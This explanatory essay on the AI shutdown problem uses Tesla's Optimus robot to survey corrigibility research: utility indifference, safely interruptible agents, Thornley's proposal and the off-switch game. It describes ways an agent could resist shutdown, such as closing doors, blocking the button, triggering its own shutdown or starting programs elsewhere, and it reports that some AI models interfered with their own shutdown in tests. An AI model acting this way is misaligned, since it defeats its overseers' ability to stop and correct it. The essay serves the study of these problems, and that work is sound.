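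Suppose Optimus has a planner, software that predicts the outcome of each possible course of action and picks the one with the highest score. A clean kitchen scores 10 points, but if a parent switches the robot off halfway through, the kitchen stays dirty and the score is 0. A plan that begins with closing the kitchen door may then score slightly higher than the same plan with the door open, because people are less likely to come in and interrupt. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote *The Off-Switch Game*, describes the problem as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The robot can have a reason to avoid being switched off even if nobody programmed it to fear that.

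*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) points out that it is easy to make a simple program stop when someone presses a button. Problems arise when a system is capable enough to consider disabling the shutdown code, blocking the button, talking people out of pressing it, or building another machine that has no button. The networks that let Optimus walk and grip things probably can't consider any of that, but a planner as capable as today's best language models could.

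The philosopher Elliott Thornley tried to work out when an agent would interfere with its shutdown button. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Thornley's 2024 argument rests on six assumptions. Some are ordinary rules of consistency. For example, an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A more specific assumption is that the agent does not care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what happens afterwards. Under these assumptions, an agent that expects to achieve more by staying on will favour preventing shutdown, and many agents would expect that. The argument does not cover a robot that counts the tampering itself as bad.

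Alexander Turner and colleagues argued in 2021, from a mathematical result, that agents with most possible goals would tend to avoid shutdown. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that feasible technical fixes could remove the threat, and that a result about most of the goals an agent might have had reveals little about how it will behave with its actual goals. The second objection seems right for Optimus, whose goals will come from Tesla's training rather than a random draw. But Optimus could still turn out to avoid being stopped, so someone has to examine the robot itself.

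In tests in 2025 and 2026, some AI models sometimes interfered with their own shutdown, even after being told to allow it.

### Compensating the robot for a shutdown

Soares and colleagues looked for a way of scoring outcomes that would make an agent treat its shutdown button properly. They wanted the scoring to meet five requirements:

1. The agent shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It has no reason to prevent the press.
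3. It has no reason to press the button itself or get someone else to.
4. Any machines or programs it creates also obey the button.
5. Otherwise, it does its normal job.

Musk's chip would enforce the first of these from outside, without any cooperation from the robot's software. It does not address the other four.

An obvious approach is to award points for shutting down after a press. If the award is too small, the agent still gains by keeping people away from the button. If it is too large, the agent gains by getting someone to press it, perhaps by doing something alarming. So Soares and colleagues tried a compensating term, based on an idea of Stuart Armstrong's, that makes the two outcomes exactly equal:

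*compensation = expected score if nobody presses − expected score for shutting down*

Suppose the robot expects 10 points for the kitchen job if nobody interrupts it, and 1 point for shutting down. It gets 9 points in compensation if it is shut down, so it expects 10 either way. If the job becomes worth 15 points, the compensation rises to 14. Closing the door to keep the parent out no longer earns the robot anything extra, so if closing it takes even a little effort, the robot won't do it.

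The robot also has no reason to make sure that the shutdown works. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent writing the control software for heavy machinery on a building site. Suppose that making the machines obey the button takes effort that lowers the agent's score from 10 to 9.9. If the agent skips this step, a shutdown will leave the machines running, which scores −100, but the compensation then grows to 110 and brings the total back to 10. The agent therefore skips the step, however small the effort and however bad the result.

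The second failure is that an agent may cause its own shutdown. For example, an agent might get 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, for an average of 5. It could build a small arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the expected score without a press would be 10, and the agent would receive the same 10 as compensation for being shut down after tails. Building the arm would therefore raise its average score from 5 to 10. A household robot scored this way would have a reason to get itself shut down whenever a job went badly. If it couldn't reach its own button, it might frighten someone into pressing it.

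Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about probabilities might fix the coin problem. They were less hopeful about the building site, because the compensation itself causes that failure. They also noted that shutdown is hard to define for a machine in the middle of a physical job, since letting go of heavy machinery at once could endanger people nearby. The same difficulty arises when a robot goes limp while carrying hot oil.

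### Training a robot not to dodge the button

A robot can also learn during training to avoid interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors for a reward of 0.6 or fetch boxes from outside for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and a person then has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. This lowers the average reward for going outside to about 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its designers wanted it to fetch boxes.

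Orseau and Armstrong's solution has two parts. When a person interrupts the robot, a separate set of instructions, such as "stop moving", temporarily controls its actions. The learning method must then ignore the interruption. Q-learning, a standard method, already does this, because it values each action by assuming that the robot will make the best available choice next, even if someone forces it to do something else. A related method called Sarsa uses the action that actually came next, so forced stops lower its estimates, but Orseau and Armstrong show that a simple change corrects this. The guarantee holds only in the long run, and early in training people must not interrupt so consistently that the robot never explores.

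Robots at Tesla's planned "Optimus Academy" will learn by practising. If Tesla counts every attempt that a person stops as a failure, training will favour whatever leads to fewer stops, whether that is moving carefully around people or working where nobody is watching. Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting the stopped attempts from the data is also likely to introduce a bias. The stop chip would at least have to record each stop, so that Tesla's engineers could tell a stopped attempt from a failed one.

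The method covers only the kinds of interruption its designers specified. If a parent blocks the robot's path instead of saying "stop", the learning software will treat that as part of the task, and the robot may learn to avoid the parent.

Thornley's own proposal is to train agents to have no preference between running for a shorter and a longer time. A robot trained this way would prefer an hour that ends with a clean kitchen to an hour that ends with a dirty one, but have no preference between one hour of running and two. This lack of preference is different from indifference. Someone who is exactly indifferent between two jobs will take whichever one adds a pound to the pay, but someone who can't rank them may not be swayed by a pound. Similarly, a slightly cleaner kitchen would not lead the robot to delay its shutdown.

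Engineers train this by putting an agent in the same situation many times and cutting its reward each time it repeats a run length. In 2024 Thornley and colleagues tried it on simple simulated agents that collected coins on a grid and could press a button to delay their shutdown. The agents learned to vary how long they ran and still collected coins effectively. In 2025 Thornley extended the theory to uncertain situations and argued that such an agent would ignore the odds of running for a longer or shorter time, and so would not give anything up to change them. The grid results are encouraging, but a humanoid in a kitchen has far more ways to affect its own shutdown than those agents had.

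### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the robot a positive reason to leave the switch alone. In their game, the robot tries to do what is good for a person but is not sure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch the robot off.

Suppose Optimus is about to throw away a pile of papers on the kitchen table. It estimates a 0.8 chance that they are rubbish, in which case throwing them away is worth +10 to the family, and a 0.2 chance that they include something important, in which case throwing them away is worth −20. The person who checks makes the wrong decision with probability *e*.

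| Robot's choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 | 4 |
| Switch itself off | Nothing happens | 0 |
| Wait for a person who is always right | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 | 8 |
| Wait for a person who is sometimes wrong | 0.8 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.2 × 20 × *e* | 8 − 12*e* |

Waiting for a reliable person doubles the expected value from 4 to 8, because the person saves the important papers and lets the rubbish be thrown away. If the person has an error rate of *e*, the expected value of waiting is 8 − 12*e*, which is 6.8 at an error rate of 10%. Waiting is better than acting at once as long as *e* is below one third.

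How much the robot gains by waiting depends on how much doubt it has. If it is certain that the papers are rubbish, acting at once is worth 10 and waiting is worth 10 × (1 − *e*), so waiting gains nothing even if the person never errs, and is worse if they sometimes do. A robot that is 99% sure gets 9.7 from acting and 9.9 − 10.1*e* from waiting, so it has a reason to wait only if the person errs less than about 2% of the time. Misplaced confidence reduces the robot's reason to wait in the same way, although an overconfident robot is the kind that people most need to stop.

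Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove in general that if the person always judges correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any pattern of robot beliefs and human mistakes, and finds that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

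Designers can't make the robot as unsure as possible, because too much doubt makes it less useful. The loss grows as the robot has more actions to choose from, which is a problem for a machine meant to do any household job. In the model, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. If the robot could find out about the papers some other way, it might do better to disable the switch, read them and then decide.

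The game also conflicts with Musk's April 2022 idea that the robot should stop for anyone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, and say it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. A robot that reasoned this way might disregard a small child's "stop" because small children often misjudge things. Musk's chip would stop the robot anyway, which is probably better in a kitchen, since the child may be the one in danger.

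### What a perfect chip would leave open

Even if Tesla built a chip that never misheard and that no update could change, a robot with a reason to avoid being stopped could still keep a stop command from reaching the chip. It could close a door, run a noisy vacuum cleaner while it works, or stand with its back to the wall so that nobody can reach the button on its neck. It could also wait until people are out to do the jobs they tend to interrupt.

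The chip also stops only the robot it is installed in. If the robot's planner had started a program on a server or passed part of the job to another robot, cutting power to the motors would not stop the program or the other robot. Soares and colleagues' fourth requirement is meant for this case.

They were wary of relying on barriers, because an AI smarter than its makers might get around limits that looked solid to them. They thought it unwise to build "a system that wants to resist its creators but cannot", and compared this to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread instead of fixing the toaster.

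Nobody yet knows how to reliably make an AI accept shutdown, and a fixed off switch does not depend on solving that problem. It also covers failures unrelated to the robot's goals. A robot that fully accepts shutdown can still scald a child if its cameras fail or an update breaks its ability to detect people. An intruder who takes over the robot can rewrite its good goals along with the rest of its software. A fixed switch is also much easier to test. Engineers can press it ten thousand times and count the failures, but they have no comparable way to check how the robot's planning software will behave in a situation it has never encountered.

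The weight the toaster comparison deserves depends on how capable the robot is. The robots at Fremont do specific tasks that Tesla has programmed, so a fault or an intrusion seems much more likely than a plan to avoid the off switch. That could change if Tesla gives later robots a planner that can reason about the people around them.

### Policies that ask AI to accept shutdown

Some AI companies now ask for models that are disposed to accept shutdown. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its in-house AI. Reuters' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) linked the draft to growing industry concern about keeping future AI under human control. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires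 models to accept shutdown and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. A robot that behaved this way would leave the kitchen dirty rather than shut the door on a parent.

Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027. OpenAI's October 2026 update to its rules, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, likewise asks models to remain faithful to human intent and oversight. A written rule does not guarantee the behaviour. *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, warns that training is difficult and that the models may not always live up to the document.

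Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued in October 2026 for protection that does not depend on the model's cooperation. Constantin (2026), in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*, reports that he wants companies to assume that any advanced model they use could be compromised, and to contain it from the start. He also wants an authorised person to always be able to pause or shut down a model in the middle of a task. In his essay, *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026), Nadella sets aside "the hard problem of alignment" and says that the controls on a model must sit outside it. He relies on a security principle from the 1970s that a program should be unable to bypass or alter the safeguards that limit what it may do.

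Musk's ROM chip applies much the same principle to a robot's motors. The main difference is who may use the stop. Nadella was writing about companies, which can decide who may use the brake, while a robot in a home may have to stop for a visitor.
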